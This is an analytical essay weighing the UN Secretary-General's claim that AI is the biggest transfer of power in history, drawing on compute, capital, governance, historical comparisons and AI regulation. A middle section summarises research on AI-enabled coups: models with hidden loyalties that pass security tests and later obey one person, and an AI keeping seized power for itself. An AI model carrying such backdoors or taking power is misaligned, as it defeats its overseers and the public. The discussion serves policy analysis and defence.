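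Most countries have no large AI data centre. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's advisory body on AI reported that developing countries hosted none of the world's top 100 computing clusters able to train large models. That can only be true if China is not counted as a developing country, and it is now out of date. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre at Nusajaya in Malaysia had computing power equivalent to about 280,000 H100 chips in April 2026, more than three times as much as Horinger in China has now. Malaysia can tax, inspect or close that site, but hosting a data centre doesn't give a country the use of its chips, which the owner can rent to customers anywhere.

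### Frontier models

Epoch AI tracks how much compute five leading developers use: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Only Google and Meta are also among the five big owners of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

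Even a famous AI developer depends on other companies if it rents its computing capacity. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic with compute and compete with it. SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with Claude and Gemini, rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. A supplier that wanted to harm a rival could refuse to renew the rival's lease, though it would lose a very large customer.

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, based on the sum of Epoch AI's middle estimates, and OpenAI accounted for 28% of that. Epoch found that they do not use most of the world's AI compute, although their share may grow quickly. Much of the rest runs the systems that select ads and posts for Google's and Meta's users, or serves other cloud customers. Anyone worried about companies shaping what people want, which is Lukes's third dimension of power, might worry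 more about those ad and recommendation systems than about frontier models.

No developer has a secure lead. Bogaart and colleagues report that on 9 November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was 169. In a period of less than two years, Google, SpaceX, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each had the largest data centre by compute at some point. All five are American, so their rivalry gives other countries little beyond a choice of American suppliers.

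### Capital

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion on capital investments in 2025, 84% more than the year before, according to Quartz (2026). For 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). These plans total up to $740 billion.

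The companies can revise their plans, which also include spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The plans are still fairly reliable. In February, Epoch projected that the largest data-centre companies would make $155.1 billion of capital investments in the first quarter, and they spent $156.1 billion, according to the June 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch projected more than $1 trillion for 2027.

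Few organisations can invest on this scale, which protects the leaders from newcomers. The spending also makes the leaders dependent on others. Epoch calculated in June that the combined capital spending of these four companies and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would need savings, lenders or new investors to keep building at the same pace.

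OpenAI has committed to spending about US$50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is about 20 times the planned annual budget of Barbados, where Guterres was speaking. The Barbadian government planned to spend roughly 5 billion Barbadian dollars in its 2025–26 financial year, including debt repayments, or about US$2.5 billion at the fixed exchange rate.

But spending is not the same as power. OpenAI's $50 billion goes to suppliers for computing it cannot do without, and owing them that much gives them influence over OpenAI. If chips cost half as much, OpenAI could halve its spending without losing any influence. Barbados's budget is much smaller, but it pays for police and courts, which no AI company has.

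The choice of country also matters. The US government spends about $7 trillion a year, more than nine times what the four companies together plan to invest.

### Votes and boards

Guterres spoke of "companies and persons", as allAfrica quotes him, and in some of the companies one person has the final say. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta, according to the company's 2025 proxy statement, although he owns less than 15% of the shares. His shares carry ten votes each, while most investors' shares carry one. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have just over half the votes at Alphabet through a similar arrangement. Elon Musk had about 79% of the votes at SpaceX, according to filings from before it bought his AI company, xAI, and has presumably kept a majority.

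No shareholder has close to a majority at Nvidia, Microsoft or Amazon. OpenAI and Anthropic have unusual structures that are meant to keep investors from having final control. Since October 2025 a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed the directors of OpenAI's business and can remove them. In 2023 Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board.

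| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Who can choose most of the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | OpenAI Foundation |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Page and Brin, if they agree |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Zuckerberg |
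| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Musk |

According to Epoch AI's middle estimates, the three developers whose parent companies have controlling shareholders used about 52% of the five developers' total compute. Four men can therefore choose the directors responsible for about half of that compute, so "persons" is a fair description of who controls that half.

The right to choose a company's board gives less control over the company if everyone else can leave. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board, which then answered to no shareholder, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered him a job, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him there. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. They had the legal right to dismiss him, but on that occasion the staff and Microsoft had more power than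 the board, and no government took part.

### The argument from diffusion

Many people would object that it makes little sense to say a few companies control AI when it is spreading faster than almost any earlier technology. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that training produces), and run it on their own machines. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

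Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch used its own index and found an average lag of about four months between January and June, so the result depends little on the choice of tests. Both comparisons leave out any stronger models the companies have not released.

AI has also become much cheaper to use. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in November 2022 to seven cents two years later. OpenAI alone now serves around one billion people.

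The usual reply is that access to a model is different from control over it. A ministry with a subscription can use the model, but only on the company's terms. Having a billion users does not change this, and may even add to the company's structural power, since each of its decisions then affects more people. According to UN News, Guterres noted in July that a third of humanity is still offline and has neither access nor control.

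Low prices can also end. Emberson and Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the supply of chips to produce it. In a shortage, the chips' owners would decide whom to serve first, and a small Caribbean customer would be unlikely to get priority.

The reply is strong against arguments based on cheap subscriptions and user numbers, but much weaker against arguments based on open-weight models. Anyone who downloads a model's weights controls that copy. They can retrain it on Barbadian law or Bajan dialect, and the developer cannot switch it off, raise its price or see how they use it. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from late 2025, fits on a single server with eight high-end Nvidia chips, which costs a few hundred thousand dollars. Barbados could afford many such servers, though the few engineers it would also need may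 be harder to find than the money.

A model three months behind the best is good enough for answering tax questions or sorting clinic referrals. The lag matters more when a government faces an opponent with a newer model, as in computer security. In October, Epoch estimated the lag in that field at six to seven months.

Open-weight models still leave their users dependent in two ways. Moonshot decides whether to publish its next model, and if it stops releasing models, everyone who relies on them will fall further behind every month. Running any model also takes chips, most of which come from Nvidia and are subject to American export rules. Both kinds of dependence are weaker than dependence on a subscription, because users can keep running their downloaded models on their existing servers.

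The spread of open-weight models also doesn't return power to states in particular. Epoch got GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, to build working attacks on recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, and criminals can download the model as easily as governments can. If open-weight models keep up with the leading models, Guterres will be wrong about the "small number of companies", but governments may be no better off.

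### From concentration to transfer

Control of AI is clearly concentrated, more in chips and data centres than in models, and more in one country than in any one company. The market figures contain very little evidence about whether companies took this power from states.

The best evidence is about who owns the supercomputers used for AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, found that companies' share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share of governments, universities and others fell from 60% to 20%. This shift resembles the transfer Guterres described, though it happened because companies built faster, not because governments gave up machines. The performance of the leading public systems also grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, which over six years would make them 47 times as powerful.

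A state can still lose independence when its share of computing power falls. In 2019 a government with one of the largest public supercomputers could have trained a model as big as any company's without asking anyone. By 2025 it would have had to rent the machines or build far larger ones. That loss might matter a great deal to a government that wants to check a company's claims about its newest model. But most governments, including Barbados's, never had this independence, and the richest of the few that lost it could buy it back.

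Chip exports are evidence against a transfer of power away from states. American officials now decide how much AI computing power China can import, a decision that hardly mattered before AI became important. AI has therefore added to the power of at least one state, and states as a whole have lost power only if the losses are larger than that gain.

Judging whether AI companies have gained power over governments would require evidence about what governments decide, which a count of chips can't provide. Such evidence would include taxes or safety rules that governments dropped because a company threatened to build its data centres elsewhere, compared with rules that companies opposed but had to accept. It would also include tasks that public agencies can no longer do without a particular company.

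## Whether it is the biggest in history

On 22 September, Guterres told the General Assembly that the world was seeing "an extraordinary transfer of power away from governments" to a handful of companies and individuals, as Louis reported in *UN chief warns of humans handing power to machines* (2026). In Bridgetown in November, he added the claim that AI is the biggest transfer of power in human history. "Extraordinary" is hard to dispute, but "the biggest" requires comparison with other transfers.

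### Five measures

Historians have no unit for the size of a transfer of power. Five measures cover most of what people could mean by it:

- how many people it affects, as a number and as a share of humanity
- how much of their lives others decide afterwards
- how fast it happens
- how hard it is to reverse
- whether the new holders of power answer to the people affected

The last bears on how big a transfer of power is, as well as how bad, because a ruler whom people can dismiss has less power over them than one they can't.

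There is no agreed way to combine the five measures. Nobody can say, for example, how many people with slightly less control over their lives equal one person with none. A strict test avoids this problem by calling one transfer bigger than another only if it is at least as great on all five measures and greater on at least one. Many pairs then can't be ranked, and AI would have to match or beat every other transfer on every measure to be the biggest. A looser test lets a very large lead on one measure make up for the rest, but the speaker then has to say which measure matters most, and Guterres didn't.

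Comparing AI with the four cases below could disprove Guterres's claim but not prove it. Even if AI transferred more power than all four, the Mongol conquests, the Spanish conquest of the Americas or the rise of the first states may have transferred more.

### Four earlier transfers

The closest precedent for what Guterres described is the English East India Company, because it was a company that took power from states. London merchants founded it in 1600 to trade in spices. In 1765, after its troops had won two major battles in eastern India, the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, home to at least 20 million people. The Company spent the taxes on soldiers, who took more territory. By 1803 its army had about 200,000 men, according to William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019). By the 1850s it ruled nearly all of India, directly or through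 dependent princes. India then had well over 200 million people, almost a fifth of humanity, according to estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison.

Indians had no say in any of this. The Company answered to its shareholders and, increasingly, to the British Parliament, which placed it under a government board in 1784 and took over its territories in 1858.

This history doesn't fit Guterres's view that power is only now moving from states to companies, because the same shift happened in India more than 250 years ago. Power returned to a state only after 93 years, and it went to Britain rather than an Indian state.

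The rise of industrial Europe affected more people. Maddison estimated in *The World Economy* (2001) that China and India produced about half of the world's output in 1820 and a sixth in 1913. The share of western Europe and the United States rose from about a quarter to just over half. The estimates for 1820 are rough, since no government then measured national output, but the change is so large that it would still appear if they were far off.

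Most of that change came from new production, which is not in itself a transfer. By Maddison's figures, China's output rose slightly between 1820 and 1913 and India's nearly doubled, but their shares fell because other economies grew faster. The transfer came when Europeans used their new wealth and weapons to rule other people. Daniel Headrick wrote in *The Tools of Empire* (1981) that Europeans occupied or controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914, figures that include former colonies such as the United States. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and artillery killed more than 10,000 opponents in a morning and lost about 50 men.

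Mottley raised Atlantic slavery at the press conference, telling reporters that the Barbados Slave Code of 1661 was the first law in the world to treat human beings as chattel, meaning movable property. Verum Signal's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026), from a website that rates public claims, calls this overstated. The code was the first comprehensive law of its kind in the English empire, but other societies had such laws much earlier. For example, a Roman statute of the third century BC dealt with killing another man's slave and killing his cattle in the same clause.

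The code was still very influential. Jamaica copied it within a few years, and South Carolina later drew on it. Under the code, an owner who killed an enslaved person during punishment faced no penalty, and one who killed out of cruelty faced only a fine. The SlaveVoyages database estimates that ships left Africa with about 12.5 million captives between 1501 and 1866, of whom 10.7 million survived the Atlantic crossing. These numbers are small beside India's population, but an owner could decide where enslaved people lived, what work they did and whether they kept their children, which even the Company seldom decided for its subjects.

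Decolonisation moved power the other way. When the United Nations began in 1945, 750 million people, nearly a third of the world's population, lived in territories that depended on colonial powers, by the UN's count. Fewer than 2 million do now. Most of the change took about thirty years, from Indian independence in 1947 to the end of Portugal's African empire in 1975. Barbados, where Guterres gave his warning, became independent in 1966. Many of the new states soon fell under dictators, and Ghana's first president, Kwame Nkrumah, complained in 1965 that foreign companies still ran much of Africa's economy. But power went, at least formally, to states that belonged to the people affected, so an enormous transfer of power isn't necessarily a reason for alarm.

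| Transfer | People affected | What others decided | Time taken | Reversal | Did the new holders answer to them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Over 200 million by the 1850s, almost a fifth of humanity | Taxes, law, war and trade | About 90 years | Britain took over in 1858; India became independent in 1947 | No |
| Industrial Europe | About 1 billion in Asia and Africa by 1913, over half of humanity | From terms of trade to full colonial rule | About 100 years | Most empires ended by 1975; large gaps in wealth remain | Mostly not |
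| Atlantic slavery | 12.5 million transported, and their descendants | Nearly everything | About 350 years | Revolts, wars and laws ended it between 1793 and 1888 | No |
| Decolonisation | 750 million, nearly a third of humanity | Government and law | About 30 years | Very rare | Formally yes, often not in practice |
| AI in 2026 | About 1 billion users of OpenAI alone, an eighth of humanity | Prices, terms of use and what models will do | 4 years since ChatGPT | Easy for most users, costly for dependent agencies | Partly, through customers, courts and governments |

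AI in 2026 fails the strict test against all of these cases. Even the Company, which reached fewer people than AI does, controlled far more of their lives. AI reaches about as many people as industrial Europe did, but they are a much smaller share of the world's population, which has more than quadrupled since 1913. This count includes only AI's users. If we add people whose bank or ministry relies on a model, AI may already affect several billion people, though most of them only slightly.

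The case for AI as the biggest transfer of power seems strongest on speed. No earlier transfer reached a billion people in four years. But people hand over little power when they start using a chatbot, and conquerors have sometimes taken power faster. Hernán Cortés and his local allies destroyed the Aztec empire in about two years.

### If rulers no longer needed people

The best argument that AI could exceed all of these transfers starts from the fact that past rulers needed a lot of help. The French writer Étienne de La Boétie observed in the sixteenth century that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and that his subjects lend him all the others. David Hume wrote in 1741 that force is always on the side of the governed, so governors have "nothing to support them but opinion".

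The historical cases support this. Most of the Company's soldiers were Indian, and it lost its territories after most of its Bengal army mutinied in 1857. About two-thirds of the British-led force at Omdurman was Egyptian and Sudanese. Mohandas Gandhi wrote in *Hind Swaraj* (1909), "The English have not taken India; we have given it to them," and concluded that Indians could take it back by refusing to cooperate.

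AI could remove this need for help. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a British research group, argue that AI more capable than people would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him, leaving no one who could refuse an illegal order. The head of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into its models. They might pass every security test, then start obeying him once an army was using them. Or a few insiders could keep the best systems to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning until nobody could stop them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) illustrates this last route with an executive and a few trusted researchers who have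 unrestricted access to their company's next model before outsiders have seen it.

If one of these plans worked, the result could be bigger than any case in the table. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), in the extreme a single country, company or person could end up with almost all the power in the world. Such a transfer could affect everybody, and the new rulers would not have to answer to anyone. It could also be very hard to reverse, because strikes and mutinies work only on rulers who need workers and soldiers.

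The argument needs four premises, and people have objected to all of them.

1. The need for other people's help has seriously limited what rulers can do.
2. AI could provide most of that help.
3. AI would obey the people who control it.
4. A small group could get far enough ahead that others could not stop it.

The history of dictatorship casts some doubt on how much rulers are limited by their need for help. Stalin found the millions of people he needed to run his police, camps and factories. Oil offers a better test, because a government that relies on oil revenue needs less work and tax from its people. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that depend on oil exports tend to be less democratic, as the premise predicts. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over many decades and found in 2011 that becoming more dependent on oil did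 not generally make them more autocratic.

Soldiers probably matter more than taxpayers as a check on government. In August 1991 a coup by a group of Soviet leaders in Moscow collapsed within three days after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that a government has to avoid antagonising its own security forces and has to fear a revolt by everyone else. AI could weaken both checks by making surveillance much more thorough and by replacing some soldiers and police.

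AI might not be able to provide the help, because much of the work is physical. Somebody has to guard buildings, repair power lines and make chips, and robots are far behind the models that write software. A powerful model also has to be put to use, and a speaker on the Council on Foreign Relations' podcast *The AI Trilemma* argued that doing this in a military, a government or a company involves significant friction.

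Henry Farrell, who also co-wrote "Weaponized Interdependence", makes a broader version of this objection with the statistician Cosma Shalizi. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they argue that even artificial general intelligence would not bring a "truly post-human bureaucracy". They see language models, like markets and bureaucracies, as a way of reorganising relations among people, so an office full of AI would still depend on human beings in many ways.

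But a coup doesn't need to replace everyone. Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that they work like a coordination game, in which each officer tries to end up on the winning side. Plotters succeed when they convince the rest of the army that they have already won. On this account, they need few active helpers even now, but they need thousands of people to stand aside. AI might help by faking the signs of victory or by doing the few jobs that people would refuse to do, either of which would be much easier than running a country without its population.

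AI might not obey, because a developer can train its models to refuse. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document describing how the company wants its models to behave, gives the same history of soldiers and officials as a reason for Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. But whoever controls the training can also train a version that doesn't refuse, so Davidson and his colleagues want outsiders to check models for hidden loyalties.

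The AI might also keep the power for itself. One commenter on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control those systems at the same time, which would make it very easy for a disloyal system to take over. This is a good reason for a sensible person not to try, but it doesn't make the transfer any smaller, because the public would lose power either way.

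The claim that a small group could get far enough ahead looks weakest at present. The leading developers' models are close in capability, and the best downloadable model is about three months behind. Other people would also have capable AI and could use it to detect a plot or defend against it.

Those who worry about this reply that short leads could grow. If an economy doubles every eight years, a country that is one year ahead of another on the same path is always about 9% richer. But if growth accelerates, so that the next doublings take four years, then two, then one, the gap widens even though the follower is still only a year behind on the same path. The leader is 19% richer when the follower begins its four-year doubling, 41% richer at the start of the two-year doubling and twice as rich at the start of the one-year doubling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls such growth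 super-exponential.

The arithmetic is sound, but it only applies if growth keeps accelerating and the follower can't copy the leader. In AI so far, followers have copied leaders quickly. That might change if a company stopped releasing its best models, since a rival can't easily imitate a system it has never seen.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known case against such scenarios is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and expect it to transform economies over decades while people and organisations stay in control.

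They separate steps that discussions of AI often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using them, and organisations and laws then adapt to make good use of them. Each step can only happen so fast, and a better model directly helps only with the early ones. Electricity is the standard example. The economic historian Paul David showed that electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half in 1919. The big gains in productivity came later, once owners had redesigned their factories around the motors.

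AI showed a similar gap in its early years. According to 2024 figures cited in Narayanan's slides on the World Bank's website, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Use has grown a great deal since then, so the figures are better evidence of how adoption starts than of its current level.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor reduced their thesis to the claim that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. This leaves governments and institutions many chances to step in. In their view, the limits on what AI can do are largely outside the technology, so a model can't remove them by improving its own design. Their example of an institution that is slow to change is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century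 technology although everyone can see the drawbacks.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI is a normal technology, a transfer of power to AI companies will be slow and states will have time to respond, but it could still be very large. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan called AI transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution", which led to one of the biggest transfers of power in the table. Europeans spread the new machines through ordinary companies over several decades, and by 1914 they ruled most of the world.

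Farrell and Shalizi describe AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution" that began two centuries ago. If so, AI's transfer of power would be part of the industrial one, and it would make little sense to ask which is bigger.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption also doesn't apply to coups. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of the labour market but not of the risks. They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that their case on misuse had never depended on slow adoption, since an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organisation to adapt. That case depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well societies prepare. They had criminals and terrorists in mind, but their reasoning also applies to an executive who plans to seize power.

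In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor also fear a permanent expansion of state power. To keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands, they argue, a government would have to control which models companies may release, and eventually what researchers may publish. They cite the US government's treatment of Anthropic as an early example. They seem to consider a transfer of power to governments the greater danger at the moment, which is the opposite of the transfer Guterres described.

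Another critic, oliviahelens, argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a change can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. This seems right, because slow adoption would delay the day when a ruler could do without soldiers and officials but wouldn't prevent it.

Narayanan and Kapoor have become somewhat more cautious about what AI itself can do. In September 2025 they wrote that researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, speeding up its own progress. In his July keynote Narayanan defended their framework "unless and until" something like that breaks the pattern. In November, with Rishi Bommasani, they announced a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that AI agents have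 so far failed their test of open-ended research, because expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers.

The companies' own evidence is mixed. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026).

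One of Narayanan and Kapoor's more specific predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, is now close to failing. In spring 2025 a team of professional forecasters led the best AI systems by 20 points per question on the forecasting site Metaculus. By summer 2026 the lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). A tie doesn't refute the prediction, but it matters here because rulers need advisers partly for their political judgement.

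### Completed, under way or forecast

Guterres said that AI "is driving" the transfer, which could mean that the transfer has mostly happened, that it has begun or that he expects it to happen. The evidence is different for each reading.

So far, AI has not been the biggest transfer of power in history, because all four earlier transfers changed more. AI companies have gained a lot of computing power, money and influence since 2022, but they don't tax anyone, command armies or own people.

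A transfer may well be under way. Companies own a growing share of the largest computers, and public agencies are starting to depend on a few suppliers. But nobody can rank a transfer that has only begun. In 1765 an observer in Calcutta might have guessed correctly that a trading company with new tax rights would come to rule India, but the tax rights alone weren't enough evidence for that, since many other trading companies never conquered anything.

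Only the forecast can support "the biggest". If AI becomes able to do most of what rulers need people for, and a few people control it, the resulting transfer of power could exceed every case in the table on most of the five measures. Nobody knows how likely that is. The normal-technology view makes it look distant, though not impossible, and the objections to the other argument are good reasons to doubt it but don't refute it. So it is defensible to say that AI could bring about the biggest transfer of power in history, and a warning would be of little use after the event.

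The forecast differs from Guterres's warning in that the winner need not be a company. A president who replaced his army with loyal machines would take power from citizens, legislators and soldiers, and the state would be stronger than before. Davidson and his colleagues worry about heads of state as much as about executives. To guard against both, they want several parties to have access to the most capable systems, and governments to buy AI for critical uses from more than one independent supplier.

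## Fragmented protections and governments playing catch-up

A law that stopped an executive from hiding loyalties in a model, or made governments buy from several suppliers, would be one protection against the transfers of power people fear most. Guterres told reporters in Bridgetown that existing protections are fragmented and that governments are behind. According to the text published by the United Nations, he said in July, when he launched the Scientific Panel's report, that governments and the public will lose influence over where AI leads if it keeps advancing and countries have no common rules for it.

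That argument depends on countries sharing the rules. A large jurisdiction can have a say through its own rules, as the European Union does. Barbados is too small a market to make a developer redesign a product, so it has more to gain from rules that many countries adopt together.

### Fragmentation and governance lag

Rules are fragmented when they differ, overlap or leave gaps between jurisdictions. A gap leaves nobody with a duty to deal with some danger. Where rules overlap, a company may have to report the same accident to several authorities, each with its own form and deadline. Occasionally two laws conflict, and a company can obey one only by breaking the other.

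Companies that complain about fragmented AI rules usually mean overlapping ones, which cost them money but, if anything, protect the public better. Gaps in the rules put people at risk. A UN official and a corporate lawyer can therefore agree that AI rules are fragmented but want opposite changes.

Governance lag is the delay between the arrival of a new technical capability and the creation of rules and institutions able to deal with it. It is a separate problem from fragmentation, since even a single world government could act five years late. Two hundred governments might also respond quickly but adopt rules that contradict one another.

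David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic explanation of the lag in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a society can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s. Planning for cars would still have been cheap then, but the commission's members thought the worst problem was the dust from untarred roads.

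Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would help. He advised societies to prefer technologies and policies whose mistakes are easy to correct. For a ministry buying AI, that might mean signing a short contract and keeping a few clerks who can still do the work by hand.

AI leaves governments less time to respond than cars did. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) notes that the web took about 15 years to reach a billion users, while ChatGPT reached 100 million in two months.

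Collingridge's dilemma explains only the delays that come from ignorance. Governments also delay rules when they know what they want to regulate, because they fear losing business or falling behind a rival. Governments delayed rules for both reasons in 2026.

### The rules in December 2026

The European Union has the most detailed AI law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 to sort AI systems by risk, and lawmakers were still negotiating it when ChatGPT appeared the next year. They added a chapter on general-purpose models, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) recounts. The Act will take full effect in 2028, seven years after the proposal.

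The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. A model counts as a systemic risk by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. For the first year, nobody could enforce these duties. The Commission's AI Office got its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026).

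The Act also has rules for "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who gets a loan or a job. Companies were supposed to comply from August 2026, but in June the EU's member states gave final approval to an amending law, which EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes as streamlining. The law moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for most such systems and to August 2028 for the rest, mainly AI built into regulated products. Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) explains that the duties have not changed. The requirement to tell people when they are dealing with an AI started on time.

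According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, also expanded restrictions on sexual deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply with the Act weren't ready. Another was the fear that it would hurt European business. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act over-regulates, but that the amendment's changes are mostly cosmetic and only postpone the problem. Collingridge's dilemma doesn't explain this delay, because lawmakers had already decided what the rules should be.

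The US Congress has passed no general law on frontier models. Instead, President Trump hosted technology executives on 29 September 2026, and they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Dominican Republic Post describes as a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety. The White House added deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

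These dates are promises, so a company that misses them breaks no law. The companies may still be reluctant to break a promise to this president after the government's treatment of Anthropic earlier in the year. That gives the accord some force, but that force is unpredictable because it depends on whom the White House is annoyed with.

American states have gone further than Congress. California's law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026, and New York's will take effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish how they manage the most serious risks and to report serious incidents. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so their future is uncertain. States also sue under older laws. Al Jazeera reported in November that California had sued OpenAI, alleging a lack of proper safeguards.

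China regulated generative AI quickly, with rules that took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must usually pass a security assessment and register the system first. Under a technical standard from February 2024, the company must test its model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Since September 2025, it has also had to label AI-generated content.

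The Chinese case is evidence that governments can keep up with AI. But many of the 31 risks concern what a model might write, including criticism of the political system. The government could adapt old rules quickly because it already had plenty of experience controlling what people write.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention. The EU, Britain and the United States signed it on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. They promised to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. Each country can choose how to apply it to private companies, and national security is exempt. The Trump administration seems unlikely to ratify a treaty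 its predecessor signed.

### One model in five places

Suppose an American company with billions of dollars in revenue trains a frontier model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to sell it worldwide. Its legal duties would vary from place to place.

| Place | Duties at release | Duties after a serious incident | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Tell the state within 15 days, or an authority within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
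| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same | Tell the state within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| European Union | Test the model, reduce systemic risks and protect it from theft | Tell the AI Office without undue delay | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China | Pass a security assessment and register before offering it to the public | Stop illegal content, correct the model and tell the authorities | Fines or suspension of the service |
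| Barbados | Apparently none specific to AI | Apparently none specific to AI | None specific to AI |

Suppose that in January 2027 thieves use the model to steal $20 million from a bank in Bridgetown. California's law is mainly about catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, so the company would probably not have to report the theft there. New York's law is similar. The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, but its definition probably does not cover a theft in the Caribbean. The company might well warn Barbados, but no AI law would require it to.

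If the thieves had instead caused an accident that killed 60 people in several countries, the company would have to report it to California, New York and Brussels on three different timetables. This would be inconvenient for the company's lawyers, but the authorities would at least learn about the accident.

Rules that truly conflict are harder to find. China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", while a July 2025 US executive order requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be ideologically neutral. One version of a model could hardly satisfy both. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid the problem by not offering their models in mainland China.

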